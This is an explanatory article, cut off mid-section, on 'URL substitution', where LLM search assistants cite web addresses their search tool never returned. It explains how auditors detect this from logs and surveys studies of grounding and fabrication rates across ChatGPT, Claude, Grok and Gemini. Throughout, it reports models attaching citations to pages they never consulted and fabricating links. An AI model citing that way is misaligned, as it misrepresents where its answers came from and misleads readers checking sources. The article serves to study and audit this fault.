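# When a language model cites a URL its search tool did not return

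## What URL substitution is

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants built on such models often have a search tool, which takes a query from the model and returns web pages, usually with a title, a URL (the page's web address) and an excerpt. The assistant's answer then includes links, which readers take, usually correctly, as a record of where the information came from. But sometimes, where the model should cite one of the returned URLs, it cites one that the search tool never returned and that the model produced from its training. This is called URL substitution, and it can happen even when the search worked. A reader may not notice it because the link often opens.

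### From the question to the link

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, contains a sample response about the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model first writes a query, "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's software runs the search and returns a list of results. In the sample, the only result is the Wikipedia article on Shannon, with its URL, title, content and date of last update. The software adds the results to the text the model reads before it continues writing. The model can search again if needed, and it finishes by writing an answer that cites the article.

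Real lists of returned URLs are longer. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations that 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated. For Claude, they counted about 17 returned URLs per user prompt and three or four cited URLs in the answer. A citation also doesn't mean that the model read the whole page. OpenAI's guide for GPT models, *Web search*, describes opening a page and finding text within it as separate actions from searching, so a model that has only searched may have received only an excerpt of the page.

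The last step, putting a URL in the answer, differs between products. In one design, the model writes the URL itself. A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and picks each one according to how likely it is given the instructions, the question, the search results and the answer so far. It writes a URL the same way, starting with the domain name and continuing through the path. If the URL appears in the search results, copying it is usually the most likely continuation, but the model can write a different one, and nothing in the writing process itself checks the finished URL against the results.

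In another design, software inserts the address. When a developer calls Claude through Anthropic's standard interface, a cited passage arrives with separate fields for the URL, the title and up to 150 characters of the source's text. These fields do not count as input or output tokens. OpenAI's *Citation formatting* recommends a similar design for developers who build their own citation systems, in which the model writes a short source label, such as turn0url1, and the developer's software turns it into a link. URL substitution in the strict sense can happen only where the model writes the address itself.

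Such places are common, though, and one answer can combine the two designs. A user may ask for "the link", and the model will write one into its prose regardless of what the software attaches. xAI says its Grok models can return links inside the answer's text as well as a separate list of the sources the search came across. OpenAI likewise returns text with inline citations, along with annotations that give each cited URL, its title and the part of the answer where the model used it. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service for running Claude as an agent, web search lacks the citations setting. A developer who wants links in such an agent's report presumably has to ask the model to type them into the text.

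What the model writes depends on both the search results and its prior, which is what training makes it likely to write before it takes those results into account. *The Library Theorem* (2026) illustrates how strong a prior can be. In its experiment, a model had to find entries by reading an index, then a section, then a page. The model had to read pages of random strings to get the answer, but when the pages held encyclopedia content, it often answered from memory and skipped the reading.

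The system prompt also affects what the model writes. It contains the standing instructions that the operator (the company or developer who runs the assistant) places before the user's messages. Amani and colleagues tested the effect of such instructions by giving one OpenAI model, o4-mini, the search instructions written for another, GPT-5.3-chat. With its own instructions, o4-mini searched the web for 634 of 1,000 prompts. With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, it searched for 478, while GPT-5.3-chat itself searched for 140. The instructions therefore made a difference, but most of the gap between the models remained. The test measured when models search, not which addresses they cite, but the links a model writes also depend on both its instructions and the model itself.

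### An invented example

Suppose a user asks when supermarkets in some country must stop using an old refrigerant. The model searches, and the tool returns three results. The best is a trade magazine article at `coldchainweekly.example/news/refrigerant-deadline`, whose excerpt reports that the environment agency has moved the deadline from January 2028 to January 2029. The other two are general pieces on supermarket cooling. The model answers that supermarkets have until January 2029 and cites `environment-agency.example/refrigerants/phase-out`, which the tool did not return.

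That second address is in none of the three results. The model opened no page, and the user supplied no link. The address is therefore an out-of-set URL, meaning a cited address that appears in no search result, opened page or user message in the conversation. Anyone with the conversation log can check this. That the address came from the model's training is an inference, though a strong one here because little else could have supplied it. Amani and colleagues rightly call their label for such cases, "parametric citations", approximate, since nobody outside the companies can inspect what a model has stored. A case counts as URL substitution when the cited URL is out-of-set, the inference is that it came from training, and the model could have cited a returned URL instead, in this case the magazine's.

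The invented URL is also plausible, because an environment agency is a natural authority on a refrigerant deadline and a page about the phase-out probably exists. The model could just as easily have cited the Wikipedia article on the refrigerant, which wouldn't look odd in the finished answer either.

### Returned or not, live or dead

Whether the search tool returned a URL is separate from whether the URL works. All four combinations occur, and the refrigerant example includes a case of each.

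| | The address is live | The address is dead |
|---|---|---|
| **Returned URL** | The magazine's article opens and gives the 2029 deadline. | The magazine has since reorganised its site, and the search index still holds the article's old address. |
| **Out-of-set URL** | The agency really has a page at the address that the model typed. | The typed address follows the pattern of the agency's site, but it leads to an error page. |

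Amani and colleagues found that most out-of-set URLs work. Of 8,930 URLs that ChatGPT cited but that appeared in none of its search results, 88.8% opened normally, compared with 86.0% of those that did come from search results. ChatGPT's out-of-set URLs were overwhelmingly from Wikipedia. For Claude, 79% of out-of-set URLs opened, though there were only 259 of them. A working link is therefore almost no evidence that the search tool returned the page.

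A substituted URL can be relevant and even correct. If the agency has updated its page, a reader who follows the link finds the 2029 deadline, from the body that set it. I think citing the agency would be fair, and better than citing a trade magazine, if the model had opened the agency's page. It didn't, so nothing in the conversation showed whether the page had the new date, the old one or no date at all.

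### Neighbouring faults

A fabricated URL is an address that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, call such URLs hallucinated. To identify them, they take each link that returns an error or fails to connect and look it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They class the URL as stale, meaning it once worked but no longer does, if the archive has a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it has none.

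The test checks a URL against the web, not against what the search tool returned in the conversation. Amani and colleagues applied a version of it to ChatGPT's citations, and it classified 2.0% of the *returned* URLs as hallucinated, compared with 1.0% of the out-of-set ones. The model probably didn't invent the returned URLs, since its search tool supplied them. More likely, those pages existed but disappeared before the archive copied them.

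Fabrication and substitution overlap but are not the same. The agency address in the example is both if it has never worked. An address the model makes up when the search returned nothing useful is only fabrication, because there was nothing to substitute for. User reports rarely give enough detail to tell these cases apart. In *Hallucinated URLs with grounding*, a post on Google's developer forum, mjmak complained that Gemini kept giving made-up addresses even with its search function on, and guessed that about 80% of the results had at least one. That is one developer's impression, and without the search results we can't tell whether the made-up addresses replaced ones the search had returned.

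A stale URL can come from the search index or from the model's training text, since either may be out of date. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center count in which a quarter of the web pages from 2013 to 2023 had disappeared.

A different error is to cite a returned URL that does not support the claim. If the model had cited one of the two general pieces on supermarket cooling, the link would have been live and the search tool would have returned it, but the page would not have contained the deadline. Rao and colleagues observe that most research on citations is about whether the source supports the claim, and that the question of whether the source exists logically comes first. A substituted URL can pass both tests, but it fails a third test of whether the system ever had the page.

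### What the reader loses

A citation implies both that the page agrees with the answer and that someone or something consulted it. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) uses a distinction between a correct citation, where the cited passage supports the claim, and a faithful one, where the passage also influenced what the model wrote. A correct but unfaithful citation is post-rationalised, meaning the model got the claim elsewhere and attached a source that agrees.

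To find citations attached to answers from memory, the researchers asked small open models questions with retrieved passages, replaced a fact in the passages (typically a date) with a false one, and asked again. A model that still gave the original answer had answered from memory. In the four models with three billion parameters or more, between 89% and 100% of these answers carried a citation, even though the cited passages now contradicted them. That was within a few percentage points of the rate for answers drawn from the passages. At least in these models, which are old and small by the standards of 2026, a citation therefore did not show whether a claim came from the passages or from memory.

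In their case, the claim came from the search and the URL from memory, whereas in the refrigerant example the search returned the source and the claim came from memory. The claim and the URL can also both come from memory, and then that sentence of the answer uses nothing from the search.

The damage depends on what the reader finds on the cited page. If the agency's page still shows 2028, the reader will conclude that a correct answer is wrong. If the page shows 2029, the reader will think that the answer rests on an official source, when it rests on a trade journalist's account of one, and will not ask how reliable that journalist is. The magazine gets no credit in either case. Amani and colleagues found that, on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers were supported by search results that the answer did not cite. Substitution can explain only some of these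 cases, because an answer can also omit a source without replacing it.

### Addresses that only look substituted

Many cited addresses are missing from the search results for harmless reasons. The user may have pasted the link into the conversation. The model may have opened a returned page and found the link there, as when the trade article links to the agency's announcement and the model cites that link, though it may not have read the announcement. Or the cited address may be a variant of a returned one, such as the same address without a tracking code or the desktop version of a mobile page. A count that compares addresses letter by letter will wrongly flag these variants.

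Anthropic makes a similar distinction to stop malicious web pages from getting Claude to send private data out inside an address. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open only addresses that the user provided or that came from earlier searches or opened pages. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes a fuller version of the rule, which also allows addresses from the application developer's own tools and excludes "arbitrary URLs that Claude generates". The rule limits only what Claude can open, so its answers can still include addresses it could not have opened.

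Other systems let a model open an address from memory, which creates a borderline case. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial research tasks, tracked every web page that models tried to open. Claude Fable 5 made 26.7% of its attempts on sites that had not come up in any earlier search, often standard ones such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission's. These attempts failed markedly more often than attempts at pages found by searching, partly because some of the addresses did not exist. If the page opens and the model reads it, the citation is honest even though no search returned the address, but a model that cites the address after a failed attempt is citing a page it has not seen.

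## How to detect it in a log

To find out-of-set URLs, an auditor compares the URLs in an answer with those the model had received before writing it. This requires a log as well as the answer. Żatuchin (2026) counted 167,551 links that AI systems displayed with their answers in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, and warns that such links are not a log of what the systems retrieved.

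Suppose the user from the refrigerant example comes back for a full briefing. The model searches several times, receives 30 different URLs, opens a few of the pages and writes the briefing, which cites 12 different URLs. The auditor wants to know how many of the 12 the model had received.

### Recording what the model received

The log should contain every search result, opened page and user message, in order. It should also include results from the developer's own tools, as in the rule that Willison quotes, because a company database can supply links. The system prompt can also supply links, if the operator put any there.

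The log should include the text of each page the model opened, because the model can cite a link it found there. With a newer version of Anthropic's fetch tool, Claude can write code that filters a page before reading it. The full page may then contain links that Claude never saw, so the log should include the filtered text as well.

A model can cite a URL that a search returned ten messages earlier, and an auditor who checks the answer against only the latest search will wrongly flag it. The auditor should instead check each citation against every URL the model had received by that point in the conversation, excluding any that first appeared in a later search.

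Deep research systems, which search many times and write long reports with citations, often divide the work among several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) evaluates one agent at a time, gathering its inputs from many separate model calls and ignoring mistakes it may have inherited from an earlier agent. An audit for substitution has to include inherited mistakes, because an address that one agent writes into its notes from memory and another copies into the report is still out-of-set. The auditor should therefore not treat agents' notes as a source of received addresses.

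### Extracting the cited addresses

The simplest method is to search the answer for anything that begins with http:// or https://, as Rao and colleagues did for one of their two datasets. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, instead parse the answer's Markdown, the plain-text markup in which models write links and headings. Their parser recognises inline links, numbered references and footnotes, and skips blocks of code. It also attaches each address to the sentences it supports, which the auditor will need when reading the doubtful cases.

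An audit for substitution must take the URLs from the answer itself. For their other dataset, Rao and colleagues took URLs from fields in the providers' responses, and for Claude that field holds the search results. This works for a study of whether URLs exist, but an audit that did the same would be comparing the search results with themselves.

The auditor also has to decide whether a URL cited five times counts once or five times. Żatuchin counts every occurrence, while Onweller and colleagues merge duplicates. The example here counts each URL once.

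### Making the two lists comparable

In the briefing, 8 of the 12 cited URLs (66.7%) match a returned URL character for character. A ninth is cited as `http://www.coldchainweekly.example/news/leak-checks/`, but the search returned `https://coldchainweekly.example/news/leak-checks?utm_source=feed`. Both lead to the same article. Normalising the URLs, which means rewriting both lists in one standard form, raises the number of matches to 9, or 75%.

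| Difference between two addresses | Normalisation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| http or https, capitals in the domain name | Ignore the scheme and put the domain in lower case | Capitals later in the address can matter |
| Slash at the end, section marker after a # | Remove it | A few sites use the marker to tell pages apart |
| Tracking parameters such as `utm_source` | Remove them | Other parameters identify the page |
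| `www.` or a mobile prefix | Remove it | Other prefixes matter, such as the language code in a Wikipedia address |
| Redirects | Follow them to the final page | A site may redirect a missing page to its home page |

Some of these steps come from the standard for web addresses and are safe. *Metadata aggregation and "automated digital libraries"*, an account of running a digital library, lists several, including putting the scheme and domain in lower case and adding a slash after a bare domain name. Removing a slash from the end of a longer address, or treating http and https as the same, is less safe because it relies on how most sites behave.

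A rule that removes parameters from URLs needs a list of exceptions. The software in *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation* (2024) removes the `fbclid` parameter that Facebook adds to links, but it must keep the parameters in YouTube and Hacker News URLs. Without them, every video on YouTube would have the same URL, as would every post on Hacker News.

In Żatuchin's main dataset, 23,027 citations, nearly all of Gemini's, pointed to a Google redirect service instead of the publisher, so none would have matched a publisher's address if compared unchanged. Żatuchin replaced each with the site name stored in another field, which is enough to count sites but not to identify the page. An audit has to follow the redirect, preferably soon after the conversation, while it still works.

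Many pages also include a canonical address, the one the publisher prefers, in their metadata. This helps match mobile and desktop versions. It can be more reliable than the address where a redirect ends because, as *Twenty-Five Shades of Greycite* (2013) notes, sites also use redirects for purposes such as spreading traffic across servers.

Normalising URLs doesn't settle every case. Textuality's *How to Compare Uniform Resource Identifiers* explains that a comparison can establish that two addresses lead to the same resource, but never that they lead to different ones, so an out-of-set verdict is always provisional. A draft from the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, advises software to avoid false matches strictly and to keep missed matches to a minimum. The same approach suits an audit, because someone will read the out-of-set cases by hand and can catch a missed match, but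 nobody is likely to reread the matches. For the same reason, the auditor shouldn't compare domain names alone. If the search returned one page from the environment agency's site and the model cited another, the domains would match and the audit would miss the case.

The tenth citation in the briefing is an agency press release. No search returned it, but a trade article that the model opened links to it. Counting that link brings the total to 10 of 12, or 83.3%.

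### Grounding rate and citation rate

Amani and colleagues define two rates that are easy to confuse:

- grounding rate = cited URLs that the search returned ÷ all cited URLs
- citation rate = returned URLs that the answer cites ÷ all returned URLs

The briefing's grounding rate is 9/12, or 75%, and its citation rate is 9/30, or 30%. Neither numerator includes the press release, because its URL came from an opened page. The 83.3% is the share of cited URLs that the model had received from any source. An audit should report it next to the grounding rate, because the remaining 16.7% of cited URLs are out-of-set.

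Only the grounding rate helps detect substitution. A low citation rate is normal, because a model with 30 search results doesn't need to cite them all. If it cited all 30 and added 30 URLs from memory, its citation rate would be 100% but its grounding rate would be 50%.

Over many conversations, the auditor can pool all citations into one rate or average the rates of the individual answers. Pooling gives a report with 100 citations as much weight as 50 answers with two each, so the two methods can give quite different results.

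### Checking whether the remaining addresses work

Two citations are left. One is the Wikipedia article on the refrigerant, which opens normally. The other, `environment-agency.example/refrigerants/penalties`, leads to an error page, and no web archive has a copy. A liveness check, which tests only whether links open, would have flagged only the second.

A link check sends a request to each address and reads the status code the server returns. Rao and colleagues first ask for the status without the page, request the full page if the server refuses, and make the request look like one from an ordinary browser. A code of 404 means the server found no page, and 410 means the page is gone for good. Codes 403 (access refused) and 429 (too many requests) are harder to interpret, because many sites return them to automated visitors even though the page opens for a person.

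Researchers disagree on how to count a 403. Onweller and colleagues count it as a failed link, Rao and colleagues leave it out of their count of dead links, and Amani and colleagues class it as unknown. The evidence is against counting it as dead. Rao and colleagues opened 600 URLs with unclear results in an automated browser that loads pages as a person's would. For 89% of the URLs, and 99.7% of the 403s, the page loaded or the site was clearly running but blocked the visit. But nearly half of the URLs with connection errors were dead.

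The share of dead links can depend heavily on how you count links that can't be checked automatically. GPT-5.1's searches produced 15,273 Reddit links in the data, and Reddit limits automated checks. GPT-5.1's share of dead links is 8.5% if all the Reddit links count as live and 26.7% if they all count as dead. The sensible rule is to treat only 404 and 410 as dead and to open the other failures in a real browser. Pages that return a success code also need to be checked, because some sites return one with a "page not found" message.

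### Looking up dead addresses in an archive

If an address is dead, the usual next step is to look for a copy in the Wayback Machine. Finding none is weak evidence of fabrication. The Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine, cites an analysis that found copies of roughly 15% of the vanished pages in the Pew Research Center's sample. At that rate, treating a missing copy as proof of fabrication would mislabel about 85 of every 100 vanished pages. The pages that models cite are probably better known than those in Pew's sample, and so more likely to have been archived, but nobody seems to have measured how much more likely.

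Some sites deliberately limit what the Internet Archive can collect or show. Lozo (2026) reports that 241 sites, including 23 news organisations, block the Archive's crawler, the program that collects copies. According to Wired's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), the Guardian allows the crawler but excludes its content from the interface that automated checks use, so a lookup can come back empty even when the Archive has the page. Coverage may be even lower for files other than web pages. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found archive dates for only 22.7% of a million image addresses.

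Rao et al. and Amani et al. both describe their counts of fabricated URLs as lower bounds, which is doubtful because gaps in the archive raise the counts. Leaving out blocked pages lowers them. The archive also sometimes stores an error page for an address that never worked, which lowers the counts further because the test then labels an invented URL as stale. The net effect is unclear.

As a precaution, the auditor can look up several forms of each address, since *Impact of URI Canonicalization on Memento Count* (2017) found that archived copies may redirect between http and https, between forms with and without a final slash, and between subdomains. To roughly estimate the test's error rate, the auditor can also run it on the URLs that the search did return, as Amani and colleagues did.

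### Logs that give the wrong answer

Some software saves only the first few results of each search, or cuts long pages short. URLs that the search tool did return can then be missing from the log and look as if they were never returned. This may have happened if nearly every search in the log has exactly the same number of results.

Other logs can leave out-of-set URLs out of the citation data. Amani and colleagues found none in DeepSeek's data because its export format attaches citations only to search results. The resulting grounding rate of 100% comes from the file format and doesn't measure the model's behavior. The same problem arises whenever an auditor reads only the citations that software attached. Auditors can avoid it by searching the answer's text for URLs the model typed, if the export includes them.

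### Reading the remaining cases

For each out-of-set URL, the auditor first looks for a match that the software missed, such as a page that has moved. The auditor then finds the claim that the URL supports and checks whether any returned result also supports it. If none does, the case isn't substitution.

In the briefing, the Wikipedia link is cited for a sentence about the refrigerant's warming effect. One of the returned trade articles gives the same figure, and the model could have cited it, so this looks like substitution. The dead link is cited for a sentence about fines, which none of the 30 results or the opened pages mentions. That citation is probably fabricated, but it didn't replace a returned source. The liveness check would have caught the dead link but missed the Wikipedia link, which is the only apparent substitution.

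Even then, the log cannot prove that the Wikipedia address came from memory. Amani and colleagues note that their data don't show the companies' full retrieval systems, so a product might add links through a component that its export leaves out. Most of ChatGPT's out-of-set URLs are from Wikipedia, as one would expect if they came from memory, but a hidden component that adds Wikipedia links would produce the same pattern.

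An auditor with access to the same model can ask the question again with search switched off. If the model writes the same URL, its training data is the more likely source. The auditor can also check when the page went online. If that was after the model's training data ended, the URL can't have come from that data, so either the model guessed it from the pattern of the site's other URLs or the log is missing something.

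## How often it happens

Amani and colleagues, in a study led by the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, found that about one in 20 URLs cited by ChatGPT was not among the results its search tool returned. The rate is lower for most of the newer models. Most other studies measure dead links or unsupported claims instead.

### Donated conversations

European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Amani and colleagues recruited 613 users through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and asked them to request their chat histories and donate them. This produced 171,264 conversations, 84% from ChatGPT. The researchers extracted the search results and cited URLs from each history, then counted the cited URLs missing from the results.

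| Service | Users | Conversations | Answers that used search | Cited URLs | Out-of-set URLs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 310 | 143,730 | 42,273 | 168,510 | 8,930 | 5.3% |
| Claude | 102 | 9,267 | 1,696 | 5,668 | 259 | 4.6% |
| Grok | 100 | 9,005 | 3,004 | 1,950 | 7 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek | 101 | 9,262 | 1,730 | 7,610 | Not observable | – |

When ChatGPT searched, its answers cited four URLs on average. For every five of these answers, there was about one cited URL that the search tool had not returned, so at most about a fifth of the answers contained such a URL, and fewer if some contained several. The study gives two counts for Grok, 7 of 1,950 in the tables and 14 of 3,916 in the text, but both are about 0.4%.

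These shares only approximate the rate of URL substitution, because the count may include links that the user pasted or that the model found on a page it opened.

A source can also reach the model second-hand. *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) reports a small pilot in which a system cited sources it had never retrieved, because a page it had retrieved discussed them. In one case, the retrieved page summarised what the neuroscientist Damasio's work implies about courage. A reviewer judged that the retrieved page supplied the whole claim in 16 of these citations and part of it in four. Checking the citations against the search results would flag all 20, even though the model may not have drawn any of them from memory.

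Abbas and colleagues made a similar mistake in their own experiment and corrected it. They had changed facts in the body of each passage but not in its title, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. A model that answered "2016" seemed to be using its memory but could have read the year in the title. Between 31% and 95% of the answers they had first attributed to memory had the true value still visible in a title or in the question.

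The donated data could also undercount, because some exports may leave out URLs that the model typed into its prose.

### Differences between models

The 5.3% for ChatGPT is an average over several years and a dozen models, some of them long retired. Amani and colleagues also give the grounding rate for each model.

| ChatGPT model | Grounding rate |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-002-render-sha | 87.5% |
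| GPT-4o-mini | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.8% |
| o3 | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.9% |
| GPT-5-instant | 100.0% |

Newer models generally have higher rates, but size seems to matter too. Each smaller "mini" model has a rate 3.5 to 6.9 percentage points lower than its full-size counterpart. GPT-5-mini even has a lower rate than GPT-4o, which is a generation older.

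The "thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer, are not consistently better. GPT-5-thinking does slightly better than GPT-5, but 2.5% of GPT-5.2-thinking's citations are out-of-set, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2-thinking also does worse than its predecessor, GPT-5-thinking.

I wouldn't read much into small differences in this table, because each model's users asked different questions. The study also doesn't report how many citations each rate is based on, so the 100.0% could come from a small sample. OpenAI may also have changed the software around its models. If ChatGPT switched from having the model type links to having software insert them, the grounding rate would rise even if the models had not improved.

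The rates are 99.49% for Grok 3, 99.87% for Grok 4 and 100% for a model listed as grok-420. The study gives no breakdown for Claude.

### The same prompts for every model

Amani and colleagues compared newer models on equal terms by sending them the first message from each of 1,000 donated ChatGPT conversations through the companies' APIs. Half of the messages had led ChatGPT to search. The researchers removed any messages that contained personal information.

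| Model | Prompts it searched for | Out-of-set URLs | Out-of-set URLs on prompts that all the models searched for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 8 of 534 (1.5%) | 8 of 509 (1.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 0 of 6,790 | 0 of 1,009 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 42 of 4,406 (1.0%) | 24 of 795 (3.0%) |

A fourth model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, searched for 584 prompts, but the study has no citation counts for it.

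Claude's result of zero may reflect Anthropic's software more than the model, because a count based on the developer interface's separate URL fields would miss any URLs Claude wrote in its text. In the donated conversations, which came from Anthropic's own app, the share was 4.6%.

Eight cases are too few to estimate a precise rate for GPT-5.3-chat. Even if the citations were independent, the true rate could be between about 0.8% and 2.9%.

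Grok's share of out-of-set citations was 3.0% on the roughly 130 prompts that all four models searched for, and 0.5% (18 of 3,611) on the rest. A few unusual answers could explain the gap, but it is as large as most of the gaps between models. A single rate for a model is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the prompts.

The models in this test came out between February and May 2026, so the results don't cover anything released since.

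### What a link check would catch

Amani and colleagues ran their archive test on citations from the other three services as well as ChatGPT. They counted a URL as dead only if the server returned a 404 or 410 code.

| Cited URLs | Opened | Unclear | Dead, archived copy | Dead, no copy ("fabricated") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, returned | 137,217 (86.0%) | 16,607 (10.4%) | 2,566 (1.6%) | 3,190 (2.0%) |
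| ChatGPT, out-of-set | 7,930 (88.8%) | 845 (9.5%) | 68 (0.8%) | 87 (1.0%) |
| Claude, returned | 4,781 (88.4%) | 491 (9.1%) | 77 (1.4%) | 60 (1.1%) |
| Claude, out-of-set | 205 (79.2%) | 29 (11.2%) | 17 (6.6%) | 8 (3.1%) |
| Grok, returned | 1,784 (91.8%) | 149 (7.7%) | 5 (0.3%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Grok, out-of-set | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, returned | 6,710 (88.2%) | 694 (9.1%) | 74 (1.0%) | 132 (1.7%) |

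A link check would have missed 98% of ChatGPT's 8,930 out-of-set URLs, because only 155 of them were dead. It would also have flagged 5,756 dead URLs that the search did return. ChatGPT's dead links were less likely to be out-of-set than its citations overall (2.6% versus 5.3%).

Claude shows the opposite pattern. About 10% of its out-of-set URLs were dead, compared with 2.5% of the cited URLs that its search tool had returned. A dead link was about three times as likely as the average citation to be out-of-set, though that estimate rests on only 25 dead links. The two services may differ because most of ChatGPT's out-of-set URLs lead to Wikipedia, where addresses are stable and easy to predict, while Claude's are spread over many sites.

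In the test with identical prompts, all eight of GPT-5.3-chat's out-of-set URLs opened, as did 37 of Grok's 42.

### Counts of fabricated URLs

Rao and colleagues studied dead links rather than links the search tool did not return, so their results are not directly comparable. Their main comparison uses DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English for which other researchers had collected answers from 23 systems. They analysed ten of these systems, of which two were deep research agents and eight were models with ordinary web search.

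| System | URLs | Dead | No archived copy ("fabricated") | Archived copy (stale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
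| GPT-4o-mini search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The range of 3% to 13% depends partly on which systems the researchers included. The test classed every URL from three other systems as fabricated, and the researchers left those systems out because they suspected that they had not searched the web. All the models in the table are also old now.

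The two deep research agents had a combined fabrication rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary search models. But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' URLs, so the combined rate mostly reflects Gemini's. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary search models.

A fairer comparison is between Gemini 2.5 Pro's two modes. The share of its URLs that appeared to be fabricated rose from 4.8% with ordinary search to 13.3% with deep research. Deep research reports had 113 URLs on average, so about 15 links in each were apparently fabricated. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent working through many steps may blend the addresses of pages it has read into plausible new ones, while OpenAI's agent may only be able to cite pages it visited. They acknowledge that they can't check either idea from outside the companies.

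Their second dataset, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Three newer models produced 168,021 URLs, of which 8.2% were dead. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the researchers took these URLs from the providers' response fields, so the rates probably measure how often search tools return dead pages more than what models write from memory. The same applies to the differences between fields, where the share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

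The numbers from Rao and colleagues give little support to their claim that their fabrication rates are lower bounds. The researchers estimate that the pages they excluded because of blocks and other unclear responses included only about 649 dead URLs in ExpertQA, or 2.2% of the unique URLs.

Like the gaps in the archive, counting pages that returned a 429 code ("too many requests") as dead pushes up the rates in the ten-system comparison. When the researchers later opened some of these pages in a browser, 99% were live. An error as large as the 2.0% that Amani and colleagues found for ChatGPT's returned URLs could explain much of the 3% rate for the Claude models, but little of the 13.3% rate for Gemini's agent.

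### Does a missing archive copy show that the model didn't search?

Four OpenAI models in the table had no stale links. Rao and colleagues conclude that these models had fabricated every dead URL they cited, which is consistent with the URLs not coming from search results. They read stale links as a sign that a model did search, since search indexes often hold old addresses.

If that were right, dead URLs that the search tool returned should have archived copies more often than dead out-of-set URLs. On ChatGPT, the rates were nearly equal, with no archived copy for 55% of the dead returned URLs (3,190 of 5,756) and 56% of the dead out-of-set ones (87 of 155). On Claude, the shares without a copy were 44% and 32%, so the out-of-set URLs were more likely to have one, though there were only 25 of them.

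A model can also reproduce a URL that no longer works. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes a link to an official science page whose domain no longer exists. The researchers attribute the URL to the model's training data and the dead link to the closure of a government site. An archived copy of such a page would show only that the page once existed.

The absence of stale links still needs an explanation. Each model had few dead links. The percentages imply about 18 for GPT-4.1, 22 for GPT-4.1-mini, 34 for GPT-4o search and 35 for GPT-4o-mini search. Even when none of 18 dead links has a copy, the true share with copies could be as high as 15%.

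Together, though, the four models had about 109 dead links. If these had been like the dead URLs that ChatGPT's search returned, about 49 would have had archived copies. Even if the archive held only 15% of vanished pages, as in the analysis the Internet Archive cites, about 16 would have had copies, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The four models may have invented these addresses, or the archive lookup may have failed for a systematic reason. If the models' links carried a tracking code such as `utm_source`, the archive might have no copy under that exact address even if it had saved the page many times. Rao and colleagues don't mention removing such codes before the lookup. Repeating the lookup without the codes would test this explanation. But only the search results behind each answer could show whether the URLs were out-of-set, and the study worked from the finished answers.

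### An early test with news articles

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025 by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reports much worse results. The center chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. Pasting any of the excerpts into Google brought up the original among the first three results.

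The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited fabricated or broken URLs. Across 200 prompts, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. The other tools did this far less often, though Grok 2 tended to link to a publisher's home page instead of the article.

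In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, 99.49% of Grok 3's citations were among the search results, and only 10 of the 1,950 URLs the Grok models cited were dead. Grok may have improved since the Tow Center's test, but the tasks also differed. The Tow Center asked for a URL in every query, so a tool that had failed to find the article had to either report that or write a URL anyway. Many of the broken links in that test were therefore probably made up when the search had not returned the correct page.

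The February 2025 test made one attempt per excerpt with each tool, and the researchers did not intend it to reflect typical use. It shows how badly these tools could fail at the time, but not how often they substitute URLs today.

### Links that work but don't support the claim

More recent studies find few broken links and many citations that don't support the answer. Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models 130 research questions and checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. Another language model judged relevance and support, and the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its factual judgments by hand.

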